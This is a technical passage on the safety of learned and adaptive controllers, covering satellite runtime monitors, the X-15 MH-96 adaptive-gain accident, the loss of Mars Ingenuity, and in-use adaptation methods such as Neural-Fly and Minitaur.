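To keep the satellite safe without relying on the network, the team added a runtime monitor called the Safety Cage, following a design proposed in a European handbook on machine learning in space. The monitor runs in parallel with the controller and compares the satellite's telemetry with limits that operators can change by radio. If a value exceeds its limit, the satellite's software turns the controller off and sends no further commands to the wheels or magnetorquers. After a set time, it also switches off the wheels to save power. An operator has to reset the system before another test can begin.

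The main danger was fast rotation, which could strain InnoCube's flexible antennas and weaken its radio link. Limiting the wheel speeds restricts how fast the satellite can turn, because a wheel and the satellite exchange angular momentum:

$$I_{\text{satellite}}\,\omega_{\text{satellite}}\approx I_{\text{wheel}}\,\omega_{\text{wheel}}$$

Here $I$ is the moment of inertia and $\omega$ the rate of rotation. If the satellite is still and a wheel accelerates from rest to its later limit, the satellite reaches about 12 degrees per second around the X or Y axis, or about 24 around the Z axis, where it is much easier to turn. The wheel limits alone would not always keep it below 20 degrees per second, so the monitor also had to check the rotation directly.

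Shutting down is safe for InnoCube because the solar panels on all four of its long sides collect more energy than it uses, even while it tumbles. The operators capped each unsupervised experiment at 15 minutes, partly to save power.

No experiment triggered the Safety Cage. This is a good sign for the controller, but it also means that these flights never tested the shutdown in a real emergency. The monitor is a separate software module, yet it depends on the same sensors as the controller, so a faulty gyroscope could mislead both. It also doesn't check whether the satellite is pointing in the right direction. (The section on verification discusses monitors with mathematical proofs of correctness.)

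### Machines that cannot simply stop

Many machines have no equivalent of InnoCube's idle state. A drone will fall if its motors stop, and so will a two-legged robot in the middle of a step. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot pause its descent, and one about to dock may drift into its target. Even some satellites would be at risk if they tumbled, for example because their solar panels have to face the Sun or their telescope has to point away from it. Such machines need a second controller that the monitor can switch to.

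The US Naval Research Laboratory used this arrangement on 27 May 2025, five months before the InnoCube test, to control Astrobee with a learned policy. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. Chapin and colleagues describe the test as the first time reinforcement learning controlled a free-flying robot in space. Both this claim and the Würzburg claim can be true, because Astrobee flies inside a station and InnoCube is a satellite.

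*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy and its training. The policy receives the robot's position error, orientation error and velocities, and outputs a force and a torque. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and no memory. The team trained it in 10,000 simulations at once, starting with one easy movement and gradually adding more distant goals, larger rotations and changes in mass.

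In simulated tests with the normal mass, the policy trained with this gradual schedule ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal in 92% of cases, compared with 10% for a policy trained without the schedule. Training had varied the mass of the roughly 9-kilogram robot by up to 1.5 kilograms, but the policy still succeeded 89% of the time when the changes reached 9 kilograms in either direction.

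On the station, the team had about seven minutes and attempted eight manoeuvres. During the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded the limit, so the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked successfully even though the ground lost its signal during the manoeuvre.

The researchers could not determine why the first attempt failed, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position because the station had moved. In their comparisons, the standard controller was generally more accurate than the learned policy. This test gives better evidence about the safety arrangement than InnoCube's flights do, because the monitor detected a real failure and the backup worked. A policy that fails in 8% of simulated trials can be acceptable for an experiment if a reliable controller is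 ready to replace it. The backup would have been less useful if the position estimate had failed completely, because the standard controller depends on the same estimate.

### Uploading a network or training one in orbit

InnoCube's software separates the network from the program that runs it. After training the network on the ground, engineers write its layout, weights and biases to a file of about 105 kilobytes and send it to the satellite, which stores it in flash memory. A radio command then selects the file for the program to load. The satellite's small processor takes about 38 milliseconds to calculate a set of wheel commands, well within the one second available.

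The satellite can store several networks, so engineers can switch between them without replacing the control software. If a new network performs badly, they can presumably load an earlier one.

An earlier project, the Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy (HOPAS), aimed to train the network on board. Airbus developed it after the Solar Orbiter spacecraft had an unexpected disturbance in 2020, which engineers later attributed to friction in its reaction wheels. According to *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023), HOPAS pointed a simulated Solar Orbiter almost ten times better than manual retuning did.

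HOPAS combines a conventional controller, which keeps the spacecraft stable from the start, with a small neural network that adds a correction to the controller's commands. The learning program tries random variations of the correction, scores how well the spacecraft points during each episode, and uses the best variations to produce the next set. The European Space Agency's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) describes the attempt to run it on OPS-SAT, a small satellite the agency launched in 2019 for software experiments.

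Learning would have taken about a day, but OPS-SAT's operators limited runs to four hours, so the team designed the program to save its progress and continue later. In simulation, pointing became worse and more variable while the network was learning. Once the team froze the weights, pointing was only 0.012 degrees better on average than with a well-tuned conventional controller. HOPAS is likely to help most when something has gone wrong, as on Solar Orbiter. OPS-SAT had no comparable fault, so the team planned to create an artificial disturbance for HOPAS to correct.

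The project did not reach that stage. HOPAS ran on a separate computer from the attitude hardware, and the link between them was slow. In a three-hour test in orbit, the program was supposed to receive new readings every half second, but some requests took more than 13 seconds and about one in eight failed. During the last hour, the link stopped working altogether.

Late readings are a particular problem for learning in orbit because the program also uses them to calculate the reward. When a reading is late, the program might reward or penalize a variation for something that happened several seconds earlier. The team decided to ignore the reward whenever no new reading had arrived.

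Damaged files and problems at the ground station caused further delays. The team sent preset wheel commands to OPS-SAT, with unclear results, but by the time of their 2023 paper neither the conventional feedback controller nor the learned one had run in orbit. Djebko and colleagues report that the complete AI control loop had run only in simulation and ground tests. HOPAS therefore provides no evidence on whether a satellite can safely retrain its own controller, though it does show how much engineering has to work before that can be tested.

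In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that most of the evidence still comes from simulation. They call for research on how to check updates made on board, how to undo bad ones, and when a spacecraft should adapt only a few parameters. They also warn that an update may damage abilities engineers have already tested.

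### Longer than 15 minutes

A year contains about 35,000 periods of 15 minutes, so InnoCube's tests cover a tiny part of a normal mission. Some problems also take more than 15 minutes to develop. The Earth's magnetic field keeps twisting the satellite because part of the satellite's own magnetism remains uncancelled, and the wheels have to spin faster and faster to hold it still. In a field of about 40 microtesla, this twist could bring the Y wheel from rest to 1,500 rpm in roughly half an hour if it always acted in the same direction, but its direction changes along the orbit, so this may take longer.

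A wheel at its speed limit can no longer counter further twisting in the same direction. The retraining episodes lasted 100 seconds and started with the wheels at rest, so the network probably had little practice with this situation. The team next plans to run a longer test that includes slowing the wheels with the magnetorquers, a task it had to leave out in 2025.

Short tests also reveal little about rare faults or wear, such as the wheel friction on Solar Orbiter. If one of InnoCube's wheels gradually weakened, the team would have to notice the change in the telemetry, correct the simulator and upload a new network.

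According to Semafor, the researchers consider the result important for deep-space missions, where radio signals take hours to arrive. A deep-space probe would need a different safety arrangement from InnoCube, which can wait in its idle state until an operator resets it. If a distant probe began to tumble, its antenna might turn away from the Earth, and the reset command might never arrive.

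## The X-15 and Ingenuity: two aircraft lost outside their design conditions

The losses of the X-15 rocket plane and the Mars helicopter Ingenuity are useful here because official bodies investigated both, which has not happened with any of the learned controllers described so far. Neither aircraft used a trained neural network. The X-15's controller adjusted itself by a rule engineers had written in advance, and Ingenuity ran conventional navigation software. The X-15 accident involved automatic adaptation that went wrong in flight. Ingenuity was lost after its mission had run far longer than planned.

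### How the MH-96 adjusted its own gain

The X-15 was an American research aircraft that dropped from a B-52 bomber, climbed under rocket power and glided back to land. Its highest flights rose above almost all of the atmosphere. A small movement of the tail surfaces turned the aircraft sharply in dense air but did almost nothing at the top of the climb, where the pilot relied on small rocket jets instead.

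This made it hard to choose the controller's gain, the number that converts an error into a correction. With a gain of 0.5, for example, the tail moves by 1 degree when the aircraft is pitching 2 degrees per second too slowly. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, and swings back and forth if it is too high because the controller overcorrects. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set the gains automatically.

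As NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the MH-96 raised each gain until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, and tried to hold it there. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the control loop would become unstable, and a circuit compared their size with a fixed reference:

$$y=|F(\delta)|-k_{\text{ref}}$$

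Here $\delta$ is the controller's output, $F$ is the filter and $k_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. The circuit lowered the gain when $y$ was positive and raised it when $y$ was negative. The gain was therefore supposed to rise in thin air, where the tail surfaces had little effect, and fall again in dense air.

The rule did not need airspeed measurements or exact knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the X-15 flyable after engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that no pilot could have controlled it unaided. In flight, it still controlled the aircraft when a coating made one tail surface 2.5 centimetres thicker than the other. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere, but noticed little difference on other flights.

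The rule's weakness was its input signal. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own stick movements often contain the frequency that the filter lets through. The gain then falls even though the aircraft is nowhere near instability.

A large command can cause the opposite error. Suppose the electronics cannot output more than 15 units. A command that swings between 9 and 11 passes through unchanged, but one that swings between 19 and 21 comes out as a constant 15. The filter then detects no oscillation, and the gain rises when it should fall.

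This second error had occurred on two flights before the accident. The pitch gain was far too high, and the controller used all the available tail movement for pitch. The same surfaces also controlled roll, so the pilot briefly lost roll control. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that the MH-96 often drove the surfaces at their maximum speed and caused oscillations in flight.

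### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams piloted the X-15-3's 65th flight. The plan was to climb to about 76 kilometres and carry out several experiments on the way. The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbs the electrical system |
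| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33–1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2:44 | Ground control tells Adams that he has passed the peak |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the rocket jets |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed |
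| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical noise reached the MH-96 and repeatedly lowered its gains. In the atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the lowest gain. But the MH-96 also turned the rocket jets on when the average gain rose to 90% of the maximum and off when it fell to 60%. The noise therefore kept the jets off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere, where the tail surfaces could not replace them.

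Engineers had dealt with a similar problem during development, when a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to turn the jets off. They reduced the effect of stick movements on the gain and changed the switching to tolerate brief dips in gain. These changes did not protect the system against noise that lasted almost three minutes.

Adams had no warning that the jets were off. By coincidence, they came back on just before each planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally. The aircraft reached an altitude of about 81 kilometres, according to NASA. By then it was pointing roughly 15 degrees to the right of its path. Shortly afterwards, Adams began to use a separate manual control for the jets. He apparently misread his display and turned the nose further in the wrong direction until the aircraft was flying sideways. At about 73 kilometres it went into a spin.

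During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum. Some combination of control and the aircraft's natural stability ended the spin at about 37 kilometres. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, its tail surfaces became more effective, so the pitch gain needed to drop.

The gain did not drop. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, so a full cycle took about one and a half seconds. A surface already moving at top speed lags behind its commands, and the late corrections kept the aircraft pitching up and down. Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. The commands also stayed too large for the gain changer to lower the gain. The aircraft broke apart at about 18 kilometres, and Adams was killed.

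### Separating the controller from the pilot and the instruments

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident. The motor belonged to a probe in a wingtip pod, and nobody had operated the probe on a high-altitude flight before. Management had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions, because the equipment did not count as critical to the flight.

They also hold ground control partly responsible. The data from the aircraft became erratic one minute after launch, and a member of the ground team reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. But the flight controller kept telling Adams he was looking "real good". If ground control had aborted the mission when the signs of malfunction were clear, the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable.

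The main attitude instrument had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. Adams had selected precision mode, but his later control movements suggest that he was reading the instrument as if it were in normal mode. He also had no reliable backup for the malfunctioning computer. The original accident board speculated that he had become disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments.

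Adams also made mistakes. He did not correct the heading error after switching to manual control, and he left the MH-96 on when he was supposed to turn it off. Turning it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But his workload was extremely high by then, and *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) argues that the electrical, control and instrument failures strongly influenced his decisions.

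The MH-96 contributed to the accident twice. Its gains were too low near the peak, which turned off the jets, and too high during the descent, which led to the oscillation. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the oscillation, though it is uncertain whether Adams could have pulled out of the dive without the oscillation. Thompson and Welsh write that the accident "cannot be attributed solely to the adaptive concept", but they don't absolve it. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would also have prevented the oscillation.

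According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended adding a heading display to the control room and testing pilots for susceptibility to vertigo, neither of which would have corrected the gain rule.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The accident shows that a system can tolerate one kind of change and still be sensitive to another, though a single case cannot establish how dangerous such systems are in general. The MH-96 had coped with large changes to the aircraft, but it failed when noise and oversized commands corrupted the signal it used to adapt. A network with memory could fail in the same way, since it also has to infer the state of the machine from its sensor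 readings.

### A modern adaptive law in the same scenario

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how an adaptive controller based on later theory would have performed. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes an earlier version of the simulation. They modelled the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight.

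With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left the planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. Oscillations also appeared in the gain system. With the modern controller, the aircraft completed the flight almost as accurately as without the fault, even though the damaged surface was only as effective as one that could move 6 degrees either way.

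The modern controller starts from a set of gains prepared for ten points along the planned flight. It then adds a correction, whose coefficients it adjusts by comparing the aircraft's motion with a reference model of how the healthy aircraft should respond. For a single coefficient $\theta$ and a single measurement $x$, the rule has roughly the form

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\Gamma\,x\,(e-e_{\Delta})$$

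where $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation and $e$ is the difference between the aircraft and the reference model. The term $e_{\Delta}$ is the part of that difference that arises because a surface has reached its limit. Without this term, the rule would keep changing the coefficient to correct an error that no further command could remove. The MH-96 had no comparable correction, and saturation was what drove its gain up. (The next section describes adaptation laws that use features learned by a neural network.)

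The modern rule provably remains stable under stated assumptions. But the 2008 simulation differs from the real flight in several important ways.

- An automatic formula that follows the planned altitude and speed takes the place of Adams. It cannot misread a display, and it doesn't know the techniques that pilots use to recover from a spin. The simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never came out of its spin, as the real one did.
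- The model has no rocket jets, although the low gains did their damage by turning the jets off.
- It limits how far the tail surfaces can move, but the paper describes no limit on how fast. The real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed throughout the final oscillation.
- The simulated fault permanently weakens a tail surface. The real fault sent noise into the electronics, and it had stopped about eight seconds before Adams reported the spin.

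The simulation is good evidence that the modern controller can handle a badly weakened tail surface on this flight path, but much weaker evidence that it would have saved Adams. Dydek and colleagues write that with modern controllers "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have been safe, which goes far beyond what they tested.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new adaptation rule, because the modern controller uses more measurements and has better starting gains. The 2008 paper doesn't test those starting gains alone in the accident scenario. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) makes that comparison in a different manoeuvre, where the adaptive controller tolerated a much greater loss of effectiveness than the starting gains alone.

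The thesis also tested the limits of the guarantee, which covers any loss of effectiveness short of a total one for an aircraft with linear equations. The simulated X-15, whose equations are nonlinear, became unstable or left its flight path at some partial losses. Fast adaptation also made the controller less tolerant of delays between measuring and acting. The modern rule is valid over a wider range than the MH-96's, but engineers still have to find its limits.

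### Ingenuity's 72 flights

NASA sent Ingenuity to Mars with the Perseverance rover to test whether a helicopter could fly there. NASA planned up to five flights over 30 days, according to AVweb's *NASA’s Interplanetary Accident Probe*. Ingenuity flew for almost three years and took off for the 72nd and last time on 18 January 2024.

The helicopter estimated its motion with a camera that pointed at the ground. The navigation program looked for distinctive points, such as the edges of pebbles, and tracked how they shifted from one image to the next. If a point directly below shifts by a small angle $\Delta\phi$ (in radians) during a time $\Delta t$, and the helicopter is not tilting, its sideways speed is approximately

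$$v\approx h\,\frac{\Delta\phi}{\Delta t}$$

where $h$ is its height above the ground. From 12 metres up, a shift of 5 degrees in one second means a speed of about 1 metre per second. The program has to find the same point in both images, which is easy over pebbles and hard over smooth sand.

Motion sensors can replace the camera only briefly, because their errors add up. If the program's estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by one degree, it counts a small part of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration. After 13 seconds, this alone would make the speed estimate wrong by about 0.8 metres per second.

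NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* states that engineers designed the system for flat, pebbly ground. This design was more than sufficient for the first five flights. The helicopter later flew over rougher ground, and the team sent new software from Earth to handle it. A large update in late 2022 added elevation maps, which reduced the errors that assuming flat ground caused on slopes, and a program that used camera images to choose safer landing spots. The maps couldn't, however, give the camera more points to track on smooth sand.

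Ingenuity's 70th flight, a month before the loss, was a warning. On 22 December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had ever flown over. Its navigation system had trouble tracking the ground, and the helicopter landed roughly, according to NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*.

IFLScience's *First Ever Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another Planet Carried Out by NASA* reports that on its last flight, Ingenuity rose to 12 metres, hovered and took photographs. It started to descend after 19 seconds and was on the ground 13 seconds later. The team re-established contact the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

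The investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, and several explanations fit the data. They think the most likely cause is that the sand had too little texture for the navigation system. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said at a December 2024 briefing that steep local slopes may have contributed. In this account, the faulty estimate left the helicopter moving sideways at high speed when it touched down. It hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped, and the blades broke.

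Nobody on Earth could have corrected the error during the descent. At 100 million miles, Grip's round figure for the distance to Mars, a signal takes about nine minutes each way. Even when the planets are closest, it takes about three minutes, so a 32-second flight is over before its first data reach Earth. Ingenuity's pilots planned each flight in advance, and the helicopter carried it out alone. Ingenuity also had no safe state like InnoCube's, because even an emergency landing depended on the speed estimate that had failed.

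Ingenuity flew more than 14 times as often as planned, and the extra flights took it to the sand. The earlier calculation of rare events assumed that the danger per hour is constant, so only the length of the mission matters. For Ingenuity, the danger changed with the terrain, so dozens of good flights over pebbly ground were little help in judging the risk over sand. The rough landing on flight 70 was much more relevant.

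## Changing the controller during use: Minitaur, Neural-Fly and retraining on real robots

The X-15's gain changer adjusted a few gains by a rule engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller has many more numbers that could change during use. The three main examples below change twelve coefficients, fewer than 130 weights, and every weight in the network, respectively. An update that can change more numbers can correct more kinds of problems, but its effect on the controller's behavior is harder to predict.

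### Neural-Fly: twelve coefficients

Wind pushes a drone with a force that depends on the wind and on how the drone is moving and tilting. A controller with no model of this force can react only once the drone is off course. At Caltech, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the force into two factors:

$$f\approx\phi(x)\,a$$

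Here $x$ contains the drone's velocity, its tilt and its motor commands. A neural network $\phi$ turns them into four numbers, called features, and the twelve coefficients $a$ set how much each feature contributes to the force in each of three directions. The network stays fixed in flight while the coefficients change with the wind.

Unlike the other controllers in this section, Neural-Fly learned from real flights. The drone flew random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. Each training step used two batches of data from one wind speed. The program found the coefficients that best fit the first batch, then adjusted the network so that the same coefficients predicted the forces in the second. This is meta-learning because it trains the network's features to work well after a quick refit of the coefficients. Training took five minutes on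 a desktop computer.

A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have identified each of the six winds from the drone's tilt and memorized that wind's forces, which would not have helped in a new wind. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and penalized the first network when the predictions were right. This moved the information about the wind out of the features and into the coefficients.

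In flight, the program updates its estimate $\hat a$ fifty times a second according to

$$\frac{d\hat a}{dt}=-\lambda\hat a-P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)+P\phi^{\top}s$$

The first term pulls the coefficients back towards zero, so the effect of old wind fades. The second compares the predicted force $\phi\hat a$ with the measured force $y$, which the program calculates from the drone's acceleration. The third uses $s$, which combines the position and velocity errors, to adjust the coefficients in the direction that brings the drone back to its path. $R$ reflects the noise in the force measurement, and $P$ is larger when the coefficients are more uncertain. The controller then subtracts the predicted force from its command.

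For example, suppose there is one feature with the constant value 1, and the wind pushes with a steady 2 newtons. With $\lambda=1$ and $P/R=9$ per second, the first two terms would make the estimate settle at 1.8 newtons within about half a second. It stays slightly too low because the first term keeps pulling it down.

The team tested the drone on a figure-eight path 2.5 metres wide. The table gives the average position error in centimetres over six laps. In the last column, the wind speed varied around 8.5 metres per second.

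| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Neural-Fly, features learned on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Same update rule, no learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| INDI (conventional, adaptive) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 (conventional, adaptive) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
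| Conventional, slow correction only | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every condition, including in winds twice as strong as any in its training. The first and third rows differ only in the learned features, so comparing them shows how much the features contribute. In steady conditions, the features reduced the error by 42% in still air and 35% at 4.2 metres per second, but by only 22 to 23% at the two speeds beyond the training range. In the varying wind, which also exceeded that range, they reduced it by 43%.

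### What the stability guarantee covers

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error $\tilde q$ shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

$$\sup_t\Big[C_1\lVert d\rVert+C_2\lVert\epsilon\rVert+C_3\big(\lambda\lVert a\rVert+\lVert\dot a\rVert\big)\Big]$$

The $C$s are constants, and "sup" means the largest value over time. The term $d$ is the part of the wind force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise, and $\dot a$ is how fast the right coefficients change. The remaining term, $\lambda\lVert a\rVert$, comes from the pull towards zero.

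The proof assumes a smooth target path, bounded noise and bounded features. It also assumes that the drone produces the commanded force immediately. In practice, a separate controller first has to tilt the drone, and software and communication delays alone were 15 to 30 milliseconds. Motors also have limits, and the team leaves behaviour near those limits to future work. This omission matters because saturated controls drove the X-15's gain too high.

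The guarantee also doesn't limit $d$ when the features don't fit the conditions. If a propeller chipped, the forces on the drone might be unlike any in the training flights. The error would still be bounded, but the bound could be too large to be useful. In one demonstration the drone flew through a gate with about 10 centimetres to spare, so a bound of 30 centimetres would not have ruled out a crash.

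The team chose to update only a few coefficients partly for safety. They warn that adapting a whole network in flight "could generate unpredictable outputs that make the closed-loop unstable".

### Minitaur: fifty short walks

In 2020, a Google team updated the weights of a walking policy on Minitaur, a real robot with four legs and eight motors, as Song, Yang and colleagues describe in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*. This kind of policy can have fewer than 130 weights, according to Song and Yang's *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics* (2020).

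The team first trained the policy on simulated robots with different masses, motor strengths, battery voltages, friction and delays. Training looked for the starting weights that would give the best walking after adaptation:

$$\theta_{\text{meta}}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f_T(U(\theta,T))\big]$$

Here $T$ is one simulated robot, $U$ is the adaptation procedure and $f_T$ is the total reward on that robot. Ordinary domain randomization leaves out $U$ and scores the weights without adapting them first.

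On the real robot, the team reduced the supply voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts and attached a 500-gram weight, about 8% of the robot's mass, to its right side. The robot now veered to the right. It then adapted by a method called batch hill-climbing:

1. The program makes ten copies of the current weights and adds small random numbers to each copy.
2. The robot walks for up to three seconds with each copy, and the program records the reward.
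3. The program keeps the copy with the highest reward, or the current weights if no copy did better.
4. It repeats these steps, for five rounds in total.

After these 50 walks, or 150 seconds of data, the reward had doubled. The robot held its body level and walked farther and straighter. In a second test, the team replaced the robot's rubber feet with tennis balls, which made it slip constantly, and adaptation again increased the distance it walked. Before adaptation, the meta-trained policy did about as well as one trained with ordinary domain randomization, and after adaptation it did clearly better.

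The team also tried MAML, the gradient method from the worked example, with the same number of walks. It did not help with the extra weight and made walking worse on the tennis balls, probably because the results of individual walks are noisy. Two walks with the same controller can end very differently, because a small difference in how a foot lands grows with each step. A gradient estimated from 25 such walks is unreliable, whereas hill-climbing only has to pick a fairly good copy out of ten.

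A poor copy can still get the highest score through a lucky walk. Averaging several walks per copy would reduce this risk, but the robot could then try fewer copies in the same time. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method tolerates a few very low scores in each batch. Some error remains no matter how many rounds the robot completes.

The conditions were partly new to the policy. Training voltages were never below 14.8 volts, and no simulated robot carried a weight on one side. But training included motors at 70% of normal strength, and weakening a motor has a similar effect to lowering the voltage.

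The policy had trained on three-second walks, and in simulated tests twice that long, some robots fell soon after the first three seconds. Fifty walks of adaptation also prevented these falls.

### Retraining every weight

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining whole networks on hardware, with more than 100 training runs on three robots.

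| Robot | Task | With the simulated policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Find a cube by camera, grasp it and lift it | Reached the cube but often failed to lift it | Almost always succeeded, after about ten minutes |
| Unitree Go1, four-legged | Follow speed and turning commands | Unsteady | Steadier, including on commands not used in simulation |
| Remote-controlled race car | Park at a target quickly | Overshot the target | Parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts |

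The ten minutes for the arm include the time spent resetting it. The Go1 result is less impressive than it looks, because the team had trained the policy on only a third of the usual range of forward speeds to leave room for improvement. A policy trained on the full range in 8,192 randomized worlds worked well on the robot without retraining. One trained in only 128 worlds scored about the same in simulation but was less stable on the real robot.

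The training algorithm uses two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given situation. The program stores the robot's experience, adjusts the critic to fit the recorded rewards, and then adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic estimates high reward.

If engineers simply continue this training on the real robot, it can destroy the skill learned in simulation:

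1. The critic's estimates fit the simulator. On the real robot, the same actions have different results, so some of the estimates are too high.
2. The program adjusts the actor towards those overrated actions.
3. The changed actor takes the robot into situations that were rare in simulation, where the critic is even less accurate.
4. The new data change the critic again, but the actor changes before the critic has caught up.

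With each repetition, the program overwrites more of the weights that produced the original skill, a process that As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". They reproduced it with a simulated race car whose physics differed only slightly from those in training. As the car's driving got worse, the critic overrated more and more of its actions.

Their main remedy is to let the critic catch up before changing the actor. They estimate that a wrong critic distorts each actor update by at most

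$$\beta\,\lVert C\rVert\,q^{M}\,\lVert e\rVert$$

where $\beta$ is the actor's learning rate (the size of its updates), $e$ is the critic's error and $C$ measures how strongly that error affects the actor. Each critic update leaves a fraction $q$ of the error, and the program makes $M$ critic updates before each actor update. If $q$ is 0.9, raising $M$ from 1 to 20 reduces $q^M$ from 0.9 to 0.12. The team also lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 in their simulated comparisons. Together, these two changes would make the bound more than 200 times smaller. The formula is an approximation that holds only when the critic is already fairly close to its best fit.

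The team then tested the individual choices on the real robots, with three runs of each version.

| Choice | Result without it |
|---|---|
| Update the actor once per 20 critic updates, at a low learning rate | No improvement on any of the three robots |
| Collect 5 to 20 episodes with the frozen policy before the first update | The Go1 and the car got noticeably worse at first; the arm still learned |
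| Mix in data from earlier training runs, half of each batch at first and less later | Slower learning on all three robots |

In a further test, simulator data also stabilized the early updates. People still had to reset the robots between episodes and monitor their safety, so these runs don't show that a robot could retrain by itself.

### Updating the model instead of the policy

Engineers can also correct only the controller's predictions and leave most of it unchanged. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a network in simulation to predict each action's outcome and how good it would be. On the real robot, a planner uses the network to compare many sequences of actions and chooses those with the best predicted outcomes.

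The team updated only the part that predicts what happens next and froze the parts that interpret the sensors and score the outcomes. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the system improved steadily at fitting pegs, attaching table legs, and walking on foam and a slippery slope. The retraining methods they compared it with made little progress or got worse.

This approach doesn't require measuring a reward on the real robot, because the program only needs to compare its prediction with what the sensors measure a moment later. The scores learned in simulation don't have to be exact, as long as they rank better situations above worse ones. But that ranking could be wrong after a fault. If a damaged knee can no longer carry weight, for example, the planner might choose a stance that scored well in simulation but could now lead to a fall.

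Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, correct a simulator and retrain a quadrotor's policy in it while the quadrotor is flying. Their program measures how the quadrotor's acceleration differs from the prediction of a simple physics model and adds the difference to the model. The quadrotor receives the new policy weights as soon as they are ready, so it can adjust to a disturbance with about five seconds of training.

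Under a large disturbance, the retrained policy hovered an average of 10.5 centimetres from its target, compared with 123 centimetres without retraining. A policy with frozen weights that receives an estimate of the disturbance was 23.1 centimetres off. With no disturbance, the frozen policy was slightly closer than the retrained one, at 1.3 centimetres compared with 1.5. Failed experiments in this method crash only simulated drones, but the real drone flies with each new set of weights before anyone has tested them.

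### RAPTOR: adapting through memory alone

RAPTOR, the quadrotor controller from the first section, needs no new weights, reward or trial flights, so it can respond in situations that leave no time for fifty walks of trial and error. In one test, Eschmann and colleagues switched it on in mid-air, with an empty memory, while the drone was moving at 4.5 metres per second, and it brought the drone to a hover. In another, they hit a drone from below so hard that it tilted by more than 90 degrees. The drone lost height but recovered.

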